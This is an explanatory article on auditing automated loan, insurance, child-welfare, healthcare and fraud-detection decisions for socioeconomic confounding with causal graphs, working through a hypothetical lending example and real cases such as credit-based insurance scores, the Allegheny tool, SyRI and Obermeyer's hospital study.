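# Auditing automated decisions for socioeconomic confounding with causal graphs

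## What is audited and what confounding means

Socioeconomic confounding complicates audits of automated decisions. A system that decides on loans, job applications or benefit claims predicts an outcome from recorded facts about a person. Many of those facts, such as a postcode or credit history, partly reflect the person's socioeconomic background, meaning the income, wealth, parental education and neighbourhood conditions they started out with. Where background also influences the outcome, the recorded fact and the outcome are associated even if neither affects the other. The auditor then has to work out how much of an association, or of a gap between two groups, comes from background and by what route. Auditors usually do this with a causal graph, a diagram of variables with arrows from cause to effect and no loops.

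A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants, 500 from low socioeconomic backgrounds and 500 from high ones. The lender sorts postcodes into two bands, flagged and not flagged. The flagged band contains 400 of the low-background applicants and 100 of the high-background ones. In both bands, 20% of low-background applicants and 5% of high-background applicants default.

| | Flagged band | Outside the band | Both |
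|---|---|---|---|
| Low background | 400 applicants, 80 defaults | 100 applicants, 20 defaults | 500 applicants, 100 defaults |
| High background | 100 applicants, 5 defaults | 400 applicants, 20 defaults | 500 applicants, 25 defaults |
| Both | 500 applicants, 85 defaults (17%) | 500 applicants, 40 defaults (8%) | 1,000 applicants, 125 defaults (12.5%) |

So default is 17% in the flagged band and 8% outside it, although the band makes no difference to anyone's chance of repaying. (The counts cover every applicant, including those the lender turns away, by what they would have done with a loan. A real lender never learns that about the people it refuses.)

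Suppose the lender predicts default from the postcode band alone and refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 10%. It refuses everyone in the flagged band and approves everyone else, so it approves 20% of low-background applicants (100 of 500) and 80% of high-background applicants (400 of 500). The system does not use background as an input. Adding it would not help, because with the same cut-off the system would refuse all 500 low-background applicants, so the postcode rule approximates a rule based on background.

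Protected attributes are characteristics, such as race or religion, on which law or ethics forbids unequal treatment. Some designers had left them out of the inputs, a policy known as fairness through unawareness. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Counterfactual Fairness* that the remaining inputs can contain much the same information. People may not notice this at first.

The example's numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic, at least for the United States. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit bureau records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. By age 30, 62% of those whose parents were in the bottom fifth of the income distribution had a payment 90 days or more overdue on their credit report, against 20% of those from the top fifth. Most often the debt was an unpaid phone, television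 or energy bill, so this measure is broader than loan default. They also studied families who moved, and found that the years a child spent in a place accounted for at least 52% of the differences between home towns, while an adult's current location seemed to matter little. This fits the example fairly well, because the postcode on the loan form mostly reflects the applicant's background, which includes the neighbourhood they grew up in.

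### Chains, forks and colliders

Each variable in a causal graph is a node. Write S for socioeconomic background, X for the input (the postcode band), Y for the outcome (default) and D for the decision (approve or refuse). The lending example then has three arrows:

S → X, S → Y, X → D

Background influences where people live and whether they default, and the postcode band determines the decision. The graph has no arrow from postcode band (X) to default (Y), because default rates are the same in both bands once background is held fixed. A missing arrow is usually a stronger claim about the world than an arrow, because it rules out an influence that an arrow would only allow for.

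A path is any route along the arrows from one variable to another, regardless of which way the arrows point. Whether a path transmits association depends on how the arrows meet at the variables in between. They can meet in three ways, and *Methods in causal inference. Part 4* gives a rule for each, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

In a chain the arrows run in one direction, as in S → X → D. Background affects postcode, which affects the decision, so background and decision are associated. The lender approves 20% of low-background applicants and 80% of high-background applicants. Postcode is the mediator, and controlling for it by comparing only people in the same postcode band blocks the path. The lender refuses everyone in the flagged band, 400 low-background and 100 high-background applicants, and approves everyone outside it. Within each band, the difference of 60 percentage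 points disappears, even though background produced it.

*On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) illustrates mediators with the best-known case of this kind, graduate admission at Berkeley in 1973. Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied and 34% of the women, yet within departments the rates were about the same. If gender influences the choice of department and the department influences admission, the overall comparison includes both the direct effect of gender on admission and its effect through department, while the comparison within departments includes only the direct effect. Both sets of figures are correct, but they measure different effects, so the auditor has to specify which one the audit is about.

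In a fork, X ← S → Y, the arrows point outwards from a common cause. The flagged band looks risky because it holds more low-background people, who default more often. Postcode is therefore associated with default, with a default rate of 17% in the flagged band and 8% in the other. Controlling for background (S) blocks the path. Among low-background applicants the default rate is 20% in both bands, and among high-background applicants it is 5% in both.

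In both the chain and the fork, the difference between postcodes disappears when the auditor splits the applicants by a third variable. That difference is a real effect of postcode in the chain, where it passes through the mediator, but not in the fork. The auditor can't tell the two cases apart from the table of counts, and has to use knowledge of how people come to live where they live to decide which way the arrow between postcode and the third variable points.

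A collider is a common effect, a variable with two arrows pointing into it. A path through a collider transmits no association until the analyst controls for the collider, which opens the path. For example, if the lender changed its rule to approve anyone who either lives outside the flagged band or has spent five years in the same job, approval would be a collider. Every approved borrower from the flagged band would have five years in the same job, while approved borrowers from elsewhere would have a mixture of job records. Postcode and job record would therefore be associated among approved borrowers, even if they were unrelated among applicants. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that analysts can introduce bias by failing to control for a confounder or by controlling for a collider.

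Collider bias can arise without anyone choosing to control for a collider. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* points out that selection into a sample has the same effect when the variables under study influence who gets in. Binkyte and colleagues give the example of testing whether a hiring system favours candidates of one political belief, using data mainly from trade union records. Liberals are more likely to join a union, and so are people who got the job. Conservatives in those records are therefore more likely than liberals to have been hired, and the data will seem to show discrimination against liberals even if the hiring system ignores belief. An auditor who receives only the files of approved borrowers faces much the same problem.

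A longer path is open if the auditor has controlled for every collider on it (or for some effect of that collider) and for nothing else on it. In the lending example, the decision is associated with default through the path D ← X ← S → Y. Of the people the lender refuses, 17% would have defaulted, compared with 8% of the people it approves. Controlling for either X or S blocks this path.

### Seeing a value and setting it

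The 17% describes the people who live in the flagged band. It does not show that moving someone into the band would raise their risk of default. Causal inference has separate notation for the two ideas. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of the outcome among people whose *observed* value of X is x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of the outcome if someone *set* X to x. *Dissecting Causal Biases* (Binkytė, Zhioua and Turki, 2023) explains the second quantity as the distribution of the outcome if everyone in the population had that value.

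To calculate it, it helps to write the graph as a set of equations, one for each variable that has a cause in the graph:

X = f_X(S, U_X)

Y = f_Y(S, U_Y)

D = f_D(X)

U_X and U_Y stand for everything else that affects postcode and default, and the example assumes that these influences are independent of each other and of S. Kusner and colleagues define an intervention as replacing one equation with a constant. Setting the postcode to flagged therefore replaces the equation for X with X = flagged. The equation for default does not contain X, so the same people default as before. They are 100 of the 500 people with low background and 25 of the 500 with high background, or 12.5% overall. Setting X to not flagged also gives 12.5%.

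| | Flagged | Not flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default among people seen in the band, P(Y \| X) | 17% | 8% | 9 points |
| Default if everyone were set to the band, P(Y \| do(X)) | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0 points |

Striking out the equation for X deletes the arrow from S into X, so postcode no longer gives any information about background. This cuts the back-door path X ← S → Y. A back-door path is a path between a supposed cause and its effect that begins with an arrow into the cause. The textbook chapter *Directed Acyclic Graphs* describes such a path as a process that creates spurious correlations, in contrast to the direct path, which is a causal effect. The spurious part of an association is the share that runs through common causes, which in the lending example is all 9 points.

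The difference also matters to the lender, because a signal that predicts default well may stop doing so once people act on it. Suppose all 400 low-background residents of the flagged postcodes learn about the flag and move to unflagged ones, with no change in their risk of default. The unflagged band would then hold 900 people, of whom 120 (13.3%) would default, and the flagged band would hold 100 high-background people who default at 5%. A lender that re-estimated its model would start refusing the postcodes it used to approve.

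S is a confounder here, a common cause of X and Y that makes them move together. Statisticians have not always agreed on what the word means, and *On the definition of a confounder* (2013) compares several definitions that sound interchangeable. One defines a confounder as a variable the analyst must control for to remove the bias. Another includes any variable that helps reduce the bias when controlled for. A third, from a 1982 epidemiology textbook, includes any member of a minimal set of risk factors that removes the bias when all of them are controlled for.

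Background in the lending example meets all of these definitions. But suppose it determined postcode only through the rent a household can afford, and rent had no other effect on default. Controlling for either rent or background would then block the back-door path. Neither variable would be necessary, so neither would be a confounder under the strictest definition, though both would be under the looser ones. Under the "helps to reduce the bias" definition, a variable can also be a confounder for an outcome but not for its logarithm. An auditor is probably better off asking which back-door paths are open and what would block them than asking whether a given variable is a confounder.

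Confounding can inflate an apparent effect, as it does for postcode in the example, but it can also hide one. The real effect can therefore be larger than the one observed, although people who hear "it's just confounding" tend to assume it must be smaller. If a system marks down members of a group who come from richer homes on average, their advantage in the other inputs may hide the penalty. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) reports such masking in a setting where sex had a forbidden direct effect on the outcome. The ordinary fairness metrics came out lower than the causal harm because other features that the audit treated as legitimate partly concealed it. The paper concludes that such metrics systematically understate harm under those conditions, but this is nearly true by definition once the other features mask the effect, and it isn't a rule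 about confounding in general. Binkytė and colleagues note that in extreme cases the bias reverses the conclusion, so that a disadvantage looks like an advantage.

Anyone with the lender's files can calculate the 17% and 8% in the table above, but the 12.5% also requires a record of background and the graph. Pearl (2009) stresses in *Causal inference in statistics* that all causal claims depend in this way on the assumptions behind them. If the files held no record of background, the same 85 and 40 defaults would be consistent with living in the flagged band causing people to miss payments.

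### Three audit questions

An applicant from the flagged band complains that the system is biased against people from poor families. The lender can reply that postcode predicts default, that the system has no access to family background, and that it treats everyone in the same band identically. All of this is true, and the approval rates are still 20% and 80%. The complaint and the replies are about different things, and a good deal of argument about biased algorithms seems to have this shape. At least three questions get mixed up:

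| Question | Cause and effect | Route involving background | In the lending example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input question: does the input affect the outcome, or only signal background? | X on Y | X ← S → Y, spurious | No effect; the 9-point difference is all spurious |
| Group question: does a protected attribute affect the decision, or does background explain the gap? | A on D | Depends on the arrow between A and S | Not settled by these figures |
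| Background question: how much does background itself affect the decision? | S on D | S → X → D, causal | 60 points of approval |

The input question and the background question both involve the arrow S → X, from background to postcode. When an auditor asks whether postcode affects default, any association that runs back through this arrow to background is spurious, and the auditor should remove it by controlling for background. When an auditor asks how background affects the decision, the association along the same arrow is what the auditor wants to measure. Controlling for background then makes no sense, since it is the cause under study, and controlling for postcode would be a mistake because it would block the only route from background to the decision. Readers therefore need to know which question an audit addressed before they can treat "We controlled for socioeconomic factors" as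 a sign of quality.

If the answer to the input question is no, the lender's rule can still be rational, because a lender that only wants to predict defaults can use a signal that doesn't cause them. But the lender can't then justify refusing people in the flagged band by claiming that living there makes them worse risks.

In the group question, A is the protected attribute. Binkyte and colleagues give an example using the hiring system, with political belief as A. Socioeconomic status (S) influences belief, since richer candidates in their example tend to be more conservative. It also influences selection (Y), since richer candidates can afford better universities and expensive training. Conservatives are therefore selected more often, even if the system gives belief no weight. Binkyte and colleagues conclude that this correlation, which comes from the path A ← S → Y, should not count as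 discrimination. That seems right for political belief, but it doesn't settle the background question, because the system in their example still favours richer candidates.

The graph may look different if the attribute is ethnicity instead of political belief. Parents' income does not cause a person's ethnicity, but ethnicity can affect a family's wealth and neighbourhood, for example through past discrimination in housing. The arrow then runs from A to S, so background is a mediator and the route A → S → X → D is causal. Saying that background explains the gap would then describe how ethnicity affects the decision, rather than show that it has no effect. Whether such a route amounts to discrimination is a separate and partly legal question.

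Auditors often check whether a system treats groups differently by comparing people with the same inputs. In hiring or credit scoring, according to Ferrara (2026) in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, the auditor can usually see the input features, the protected attributes and the resulting ranking, but not how the model computes its scores. A gap between groups may arise only because the protected attribute correlates with a legitimate feature such as education. Ferrara therefore tests whether the ranking still depends on the attribute after accounting for the observed features. This test would detect a system that ranks one group below another with identical qualifications.

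That test is useful for detecting a specific fault. But the same logic detects nothing when applied to background in the lending example, because background makes no difference to the decision within each postcode band. Wherever the observed features are mediators, the test removes the part of the effect that passes through them, so it can miss a very large gap.

Nothing in the example's graph points into S, the applicant's background, so the approval rate at each level of S is the same whether S is observed or set. The lender would approve 20% of applicants if everyone had low background and 80% if everyone had high background. No experiment could test this because nobody can assign people a different childhood, so an auditor has to get these rates from records and a defensible graph.

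The effect of background on approval also depends on where the lender sets its cut-off. Background changes the risk of default by 15 percentage points and the chance of approval by 60, and this holds for any cut-off between 8% and 17%. Above 17% the lender would approve everyone, and below 8% it would refuse everyone. In either case, background would have no effect on the decision, though it would affect default as much as before.

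## How socioeconomic background gets into the inputs

In the lending example, socioeconomic background affects the lender's data through one arrow, S → X, because it influences where people live. In real systems, it can also affect which facts an agency holds about a person, how the agency records the outcome, and whose files the system scores. Each route requires a different kind of evidence. The best-known cases often provide less evidence about background than people assume, partly because most of them measured race.

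### Background causes the input

Since the mid-1990s, US car insurers have set premiums partly by credit-based insurance scores. These summarise a driver's credit history (late payments, debts close to the credit limit, the age of the accounts) and predict the cost of claims. A low score does not make anyone crash, so the association presumably comes from common causes. Background (S) is one candidate. Another is a general carefulness (C) with both money and cars:

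S → X, S → Y, X ← C → Y

Here X is the score and Y is the cost of claims. Congress asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, whether the scores were merely proxies for ethnicity or income. The FTC's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007) used 1.4 million policies from five insurers, which together had 27% of the market in 2000. The FTC took ethnicity from Social Security records. It had no data on individual incomes, so it used the median income of each driver's census tract.

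The FTC first modelled claims from the score and ordinary risk factors such as age and driving history, then added ethnicity and neighbourhood income. If the score had only been a proxy for those two, its effect would have disappeared. The table shows how much more a driver in the lowest-scoring tenth cost than one in the highest-scoring tenth.

| Type of cover | Without ethnicity and neighbourhood income | With both |
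|---|---|---|
| Injury to others | 2.20 times | 2.10 times |
| Collision | 2.03 times | 1.93 times |
| Theft and other damage | 1.95 times | 1.74 times |

The added variables account for about 8% of the excess cost for injury, 10% for collision, 22% for theft and other damage, and none for damage to other people's property. The FTC distrusted the 22% figure because it had no good measure of local differences in that risk. Scores also predicted claims within each ethnic group and within each band of neighbourhood income.

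The FTC concluded that the proxy effect was small. That conclusion is reasonable for ethnicity but much weaker for socioeconomic background, because tract income is a rough measure of a driver's own income and a poor measure of wealth or parents' education. In low-to-moderate-income neighbourhoods, 15% of drivers were in the lowest tenth of scores and 8% in the highest tenth. The FTC accepted that the link might look weak only because it had income data for neighbourhoods, not individual drivers. Controlling for a rough measure of a confounder usually removes only part of the confounding. One of the five commissioners, Pamela Jones Harbour, dissented because, as insideARM reported, she distrusted "the integrity of the underlying data set".

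The study also left open why scores predict claims. The FTC tested one explanation, that people with low scores can't afford to maintain their cars. If so, the gap in claims between the lowest and highest tenths of scores should be much smaller for new cars, but the ratio was 1.68 for the newest cars and 1.81 for the oldest. *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* (Barry and Charpentier, 2022) describes the later argument before US insurance regulators. Insurers said that good scores reflect careful behaviour. Their opponents said that scores predict whether drivers file a claim after an accident, not whether they have one, and that the real cause is therefore the driver's economic position.

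Newer evidence from home insurance gives the opponents some support. In *Pricing Protection*, Blonz, Hossain and colleagues (2026) linked 70 million policies to mortgage records and found that homeowners with low credit scores pay 24% more for identical coverage. The difference persists among new homes, so deferred maintenance does not explain it. Claims are more frequent in ZIP codes with lower average scores, possibly because people without savings have to claim for damage that others pay for themselves. If so, background would be a confounder, through S → X and S → filing a claim → Y, but area averages can't establish that about individuals. The evidence so far shows a solid correlation between scores and claims and a small amount of confounding by ethnicity, but the amount of confounding by personal background is unknown.

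Insurers still use the scores. Consumer Federation of America (2023), a campaign group, calculated that drivers with poor credit pay 115% more for car insurance than drivers with excellent credit. At that time, California, Hawaii and Massachusetts did not allow car insurers to use the scores. The companies and trade bodies that NPR (2025) contacted all defended the practice. Newsweek (2026) reported on bills to restrict it in New York, Oklahoma and Pennsylvania.

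### Background decides what gets recorded

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a statistical model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since 2016 to help staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the tool estimates the probability that serious safety problems will lead a judge to remove the child from home within two years. Call screeners see the result alongside the other information in the report. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes the research data behind the tool as roughly 80,000 calls linked to records from child protection, mental health, and drug and alcohol services.

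These are mostly records of *public* services. A family that pays privately for a therapist or a rehabilitation clinic may leave no trace in them. If T is the true history and X the record of it, the graph is:

S → X ← T → Y, X → D

In a hypothetical county, for example, 100 of 1,000 poorer families and 100 of 1,000 richer families have a parent with a drug problem. The county has records of the problem for 80 of the poorer families and 20 of the richer ones. A system that relies on these records would mark four times as many poorer families as risky, although the problem is equally common in both groups. The absence of a record is also misleading. Among families without one, 20 of 920 poorer families (2.2%) have the problem, compared with 80 of 980 richer families (8.2%). Having no record is therefore a better sign for a poorer family than for a richer one, but a system that cannot distinguish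 the two groups would treat it as equally good for both.

It isn't clear how large this effect is in Allegheny. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) raises the possibility that families in poverty may be at a disadvantage because government holds more comprehensive data on them. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union, examined how the tool's design choices work as policy decisions. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), which took part in the audit, was concerned about how long the records last. HRDAG (2023) quotes the team's objection that some predictors cast "permanent suspicion" on families and give them no recourse.

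To measure the effect, an auditor would need information missing from the county's files, for example from a survey asking rich and poor families about treatment wherever they received it. Without that information, the case shows a plausible mechanism but doesn't establish confounding or a measured correlation with background. The best evidence on the tool's effects concerns race. In a study accepted in May 2026, Rittenhouse and colleagues used the tool's introduction to estimate its effects and found that it reduced the gaps between Black and white children in screening decisions and in removals from home. That result is causal, but it compares staff who have the tool with staff who don't, and a tool can improve on unaided staff while still counting poor families' troubles more fully than rich families'.

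Allegheny County still uses the tool and, according to its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page, has helped other places assess similar models. In Chile, an outside audit of the country's Childhood Alert System found that it relied on variables that measured poverty instead of safety and directed interventions at poor neighbourhoods, according to *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024). The ministry rejected the results.

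### Background distorts the outcome label

A system learns from the outcome that somebody recorded, which may not be the one that matters. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, give the two separate nodes in their causal diagram. Y* is the outcome that decision-makers care about, and Y is the stand-in that the data contain. Background can affect the stand-in directly:

Y* → Y ← S

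The standard example is a commercial system used in US hospitals to select patients for extra care, studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019). The programme was for people with the greatest medical need (Y*), but the system predicted their future medical spending (Y). Black patients had cost less than equally sick white patients, so the system ranked them lower. At the score that led to automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Removing this gap would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

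This is stronger evidence than most audits have, because the researchers had records of both illness and spending and could measure the error in the label. But they measured it by race, and their data did not separate the possible causes of Black patients' lower spending. Poverty probably explains some of it, since poor patients find it harder to get to a doctor even when they have insurance, but distrust of doctors or the way doctors treat Black patients might also contribute. The researchers later worked with the system's manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the disparity by 84%.

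The obvious remedy is to predict the outcome that matters, but often nobody has recorded it. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) asked what designers should do when they have to predict a proxy instead. Using the data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, which were synthetic to protect the patients, they trained two models to predict spending. One used all 150 available predictors, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past spending and demographics. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and also more Black patients.

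It may seem odd that less information gives better predictions. Their example of arrests explains it. US courts use risk scores to help decide whom to detain, and designers train these scores on later arrests because nobody observes offending itself. Background influences where people live, and police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others. Let N be the level of policing in a person's neighbourhood, B₀ and B₁ their offending before and after the court's decision, and R₀ and R₁ the arrests on record:

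N → R₀ ← B₀

N → R₁ ← B₁

B₀ and B₁ are also correlated through unrecorded causes. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one from the more heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer to build up the same record there. That person is therefore likely to offend less in future, yet more likely to be arrested again. In the graph, past arrests are a collider, and holding them fixed creates a negative association between policing and offending.

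Zanger-Tishler and colleagues quantify this with a linear model in which every variable has variance 1. Policing and offending each affect arrests with strength 0.4, the covariance between past and future offending is 0.4, and neighbourhood has no effect on offending. With past arrests held fixed, the covariance of policing with future arrests is 0.31, and its covariance with future offending is −0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or −0.064. Including neighbourhood in a model therefore improves its predictions of arrests but worsens its predictions of offending. The formulas are in the supplement to the published version, Zanger-Tishler (2024).

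Their general rule is to leave out an input if its correlations with the recorded outcome and the true outcome, given the other inputs, have opposite signs. They prove this for average squared error, in models where the prediction is linear in that input. The rule is cautious, because by the same formulas leaving the input out also helps when both covariances are positive and the one with the true outcome is less than half the one with the recorded outcome. In the arrest model, neighbourhood could affect offending with a strength of up to about 0.38, nearly as much as it affects arrests, and the court would still do better without it.

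To apply the rule, a designer has to know how the input relates to an outcome that nobody has observed. The team also used real records of 25,918 felony cases from a large US county, but had to simulate future offending. The model without location did better when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others with the same age and record, and worse when they assumed that these people were sufficiently more likely to offend. Because the result depends on these assumptions, it doesn't show that policing confounds any actual court's scores.

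Some direct evidence supports the arrow from policing to the record. The team cites a study that measured speeding from the movement of mobile phones and found that the number of tickets differed between neighbourhoods even where people sped equally. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) simulated unequal arrest rates and concluded that risk scores can carry a bias that no check based on arrests alone would detect. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) estimated the bias in the data behind COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use, and found it similar in size to earlier estimates of bias in arrests. The paper calls this a strong indication, though not conclusive proof, that arrests are the source. "Strong" seems generous, because two biases of similar size can have different causes.

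### Background decides who is scored

The Dutch government's SyRI (short for System Risk Indication) linked records from several public bodies to look for fraud in benefits and taxes and breaches of labour law. It produced reports on people whom the authorities might investigate. The authorities chose the districts where they ran it, and they chose what they called problem districts, with many poor residents. If E is whether the authorities examine a person and F is whether the person has committed fraud, the fraud on record (Y) depends on both:

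S → E → Y ← F

Suppose two districts each have 1,000 benefit recipients, 50 of whom are cheating. Investigators check everyone in the poor district and one person in ten in the rich one, so they find about 50 cases in the poor district and 5 in the rich one. Dividing by the number of recipients gives fraud rates of 5% and 0.5%, and a model trained on these results would treat living in the poor district as a warning sign. Dividing by the number of people checked gives 5% in both, but that works only if the agency kept a list of the people it checked and cleared, and chose whom to check in a way unrelated to fraud.

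In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, and the government stopped using the system. The court noted that SyRI had run only in problem districts, and that it could create links based on bias against people with lower socioeconomic status or a migrant background. But the state had never disclosed the risk model, so neither the court nor anyone else could check whether this had happened. SyRI is good evidence of unequal exposure, since nobody in an unselected district could be on the list, but not of confounding, or even of a correlation between background and risk scores among the people it covered.

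In 2024 Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* reported that a model at Sweden's social insurance agency selected people with low incomes and people without a degree for fraud investigations more often than others. This is a correlation between background and the decision. An auditor would need to compare the model's selections with claims checked at random to learn whether it was unfair to these people or only reflected real differences in overclaiming.

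### Why deleting the field does not help

A common response to all this is to remove background from the data. Suppose the lender had recorded it, and fitted this equation to its applicants:

default rate = a + bX + cS

X is 1 in the flagged band and 0 outside it, and S is 1 for low background and 0 for high. In the example, a is 5%, c is 15 percentage points, and b, the weight on postcode, is 0. If the lender deletes S and refits the equation, the weight on postcode becomes b + cd, where d is the difference between the bands in the share of low-background applicants. That share is 80% in the flagged band and 20% outside it, so the new weight is 0 + 15 × 0.6 = 9 points, the whole gap between 17% in the flagged band and 8% outside it. Statisticians call this omitted variable bias, and the FTC used the same idea to define a proxy. Deleting postcode as well would move some of the weight to the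 next input that correlates with background, and deleting that input would move some to the one after it.

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications for closer investigation. *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* reported in 2025 that the city left out nationality, gender and age, and avoided obvious proxies such as postcodes. The first version still wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones. The city reweighted the training data to correct this, but in a live pilot the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and the city dropped the project. Errors were therefore correlated with nationality even though it was not an input, but the reports do not establish how much of that correlation came from applicants' economic circumstances.

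Banning an input that correlates with socioeconomic background, rather than background itself, can affect decisions. Washington State briefly banned insurers from using credit information, and Blonz and colleagues compared homeowners' premiums before, during and after the ban. During the ban, homeowners with low credit scores paid about $175 less per year and those with high scores paid about $100 more. The ban removed about 70% of the link between credit score and premium. It began and ended within about a year, so the comparison is good causal evidence of its effect. Some of the remaining 30% probably comes from other factors that insurers use to set prices and that correlate with poor credit, such as past claims.

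Another option is to include the field when fitting the model but leave it out when making predictions. The lender would estimate b and c together, then give each applicant the average prediction over both backgrounds. Since b is 0, everyone would get a predicted risk of 12.5%, and the lender could no longer tell applicants apart. The FTC did something similar with insurance scores, and the increase in predicted risk that the scores gave African Americans shrank only from 10% to 8.9%. Most of the scores' predictive power remained after the controls, so there was little to remove. The FTC tried several other ways of building a score and found none that predicted claims as well with smaller gaps between ethnic groups.

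Keeping a field such as race can also do harm when the label is wrong. A model that predicts medical spending with race as an input would predict lower spending for Black patients than for equally ill white patients, and would move Black patients further down the list for extra care.

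## Drawing the causal graph of a decision system

Before an auditor can measure how much of a gap comes from socioeconomic background, someone has to decide which variables affect which. Data can rule out some graphs but rarely all but one, so most of the work is finding out how the lender operates and how its applicants came to live where they do.

### The procedure, applied to the lender

The auditor starts with the question the audit is meant to answer, because it determines which parts of the graph need the most care. To learn whether postcode affects default, the auditor needs to include every common cause of the two. An audit of how background affects approval can leave out default, but it needs every route from background to the decision and anything that influences background.

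Next comes the world that produced the training data. Suppose the lender's model learned from old loans, which loan officers had approved after an interview. The officers knew the postcode and could guess at background from an applicant's job, clothes or accent, so their decision (D₀) has arrows from both:

S → X, S → Y, X → D₀ ← S

The files show repayments only for people the officers approved. D₀ is a collider, so postcode and background may be associated differently among past borrowers than among applicants. The default rates for each combination of background and postcode band would still be right if the officers used nothing else that predicts default.

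The deployed system gets a separate graph. Arrows into the decision (D) can come only from the system's inputs. The only input here is the postcode band (X), so the graph has X → D. There is no arrow from default to the decision, because the lender trained the model on other people's defaults and the applicant's own has not happened yet. If staff can override the system, the auditor should draw its score and the final decision as separate nodes, with arrows into the decision from whatever the staff see.

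*A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness* (Lam, 2024) gives a general template. In its credit version, unobserved creditworthiness affects both the recorded data (income and credit history) and the outcome. The data determine the decision, which also affects the outcome. The lending example has no arrow from decision to outcome because Y means what the applicant would do with a loan. If Y meant defaults on the lender's books, the graph would need that arrow, because an applicant can default only if the lender grants the loan.

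The auditor then adds common causes, including those nobody recorded. For instance, a divorce can push someone into a cheaper postcode (X) and also make them miss payments (Y). The lender has no record of divorces, but the auditor still includes divorce in the graph, either as a dashed node U with X ← U → Y or as a two-headed arrow X ↔ Y. Leaving it out would mean assuming that no such cause exists.

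Every arrow needs a reason, and so does every missing arrow. The lender's four variables make six pairs:

| Pair | Arrow | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Background and postcode | S → X | Childhood comes before the present address, and the bands differ in background |
| Background and default | S → Y | Childhood comes before the loan, and default rates differ by background |
| Postcode and decision | X → D | The system's specification |
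| Postcode and default | None | Within each background group, default is equally common in both bands |
| Background and decision | None | The system has no field for background |
| Default and decision | None | The decision comes first, and Y is what the applicant would do with a loan |

Time order is usually the easiest way to justify which direction an arrow can point. Ferrara uses it to rule out any arrow from a system's ranking to its inputs, because the inputs existed first. But time order can't establish whether there is an arrow at all. The auditor needs an experiment or knowledge of the institution for that, such as a specification or interviews with staff. For example, if a city gave out housing vouchers by lottery, the auditor could compare the default rates of winners and losers to see whether moving out of the flagged band affects default.

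Finally, the auditor lists the independences that the graph implies and checks them against the data. By the blocking rules, the graph without divorce implies that postcode and default are independent among people of the same background. They are, since low-background applicants default at the same 20% rate in the flagged band (80 of 400) and outside it (20 of 100). A graph with divorce does not imply this independence, so the auditor has some reason to drop the dashed divorce node. The graph also implies that background and decision are independent within a postcode band. If the lender had approved a few high-background applicants from the flagged band, either the system would have an undisclosed input or staff would be overriding it.

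These checks are weaker than they look. With groups of 400 and 100, the standard error of the difference in default rates is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 400 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 100) ≈ 4.5 percentage points

so the data are compatible with a true difference of up to about 9 points in either direction. Two influences could also cancel out. And a failed check does not show where the mistake is. If 88 of the 400 had defaulted (22%) and 12 of the 100 (12%), the auditor would know that the graph lacked something, but it could be an effect of living in the band or an effect of divorce.

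### Why background is hard to draw

The single node S stands for several things. Wealth and income can each affect both where people live and whether they default, which gives two back-door paths:

X ← wealth → Y

X ← income → Y

An auditor who has only income can block one of them. The write-up may still say that the audit controlled for socioeconomic background.

Background also has to have a date, because a person's income today is partly a result of where they started. In a place where living in a flagged postcode puts good jobs out of reach, income could appear on both sides of the postcode:

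income in 2020 → postcode in 2022 → income in 2024 → default

Controlling for the 2020 figure removes confounding. Controlling for the 2024 figure removes part of the effect that the auditor wants to measure.

Dates also let a graph without loops show feedback. Lam points out that the outcome of one decision may become the data for the next, and represents this with system dynamics, a way of modelling feedback loops. A graph without loops can instead give each round of decisions its own nodes, so that this year's decision affects this year's outcome, which affects next year's credit history.

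The graph should also distinguish a person from a place. In the lending example, the neighbourhood where an applicant grew up is part of S, while X records the neighbourhood where they live now.

### People and places

Fairness research has mostly used graphs in which every node describes one person. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (Tang, London and colleagues, 2026) argues that such graphs miss social determinants, which it defines as features of a place, institution or policy that directly influence people without being any one person's attribute, such as the quality of local schools. The usual test data make the problem worse. The Adult data set, a census extract used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, has no addresses, and a newer package for building similar tasks drops addresses from all but one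 task.

Many neighbourhood variables are averages over residents. A person's income affects the average, and the neighbourhood affects the person's income, so the graph has a loop. Raising one person's income would also affect the neighbours, but causal inference usually assumes that treating one person does not affect anyone else's outcome.

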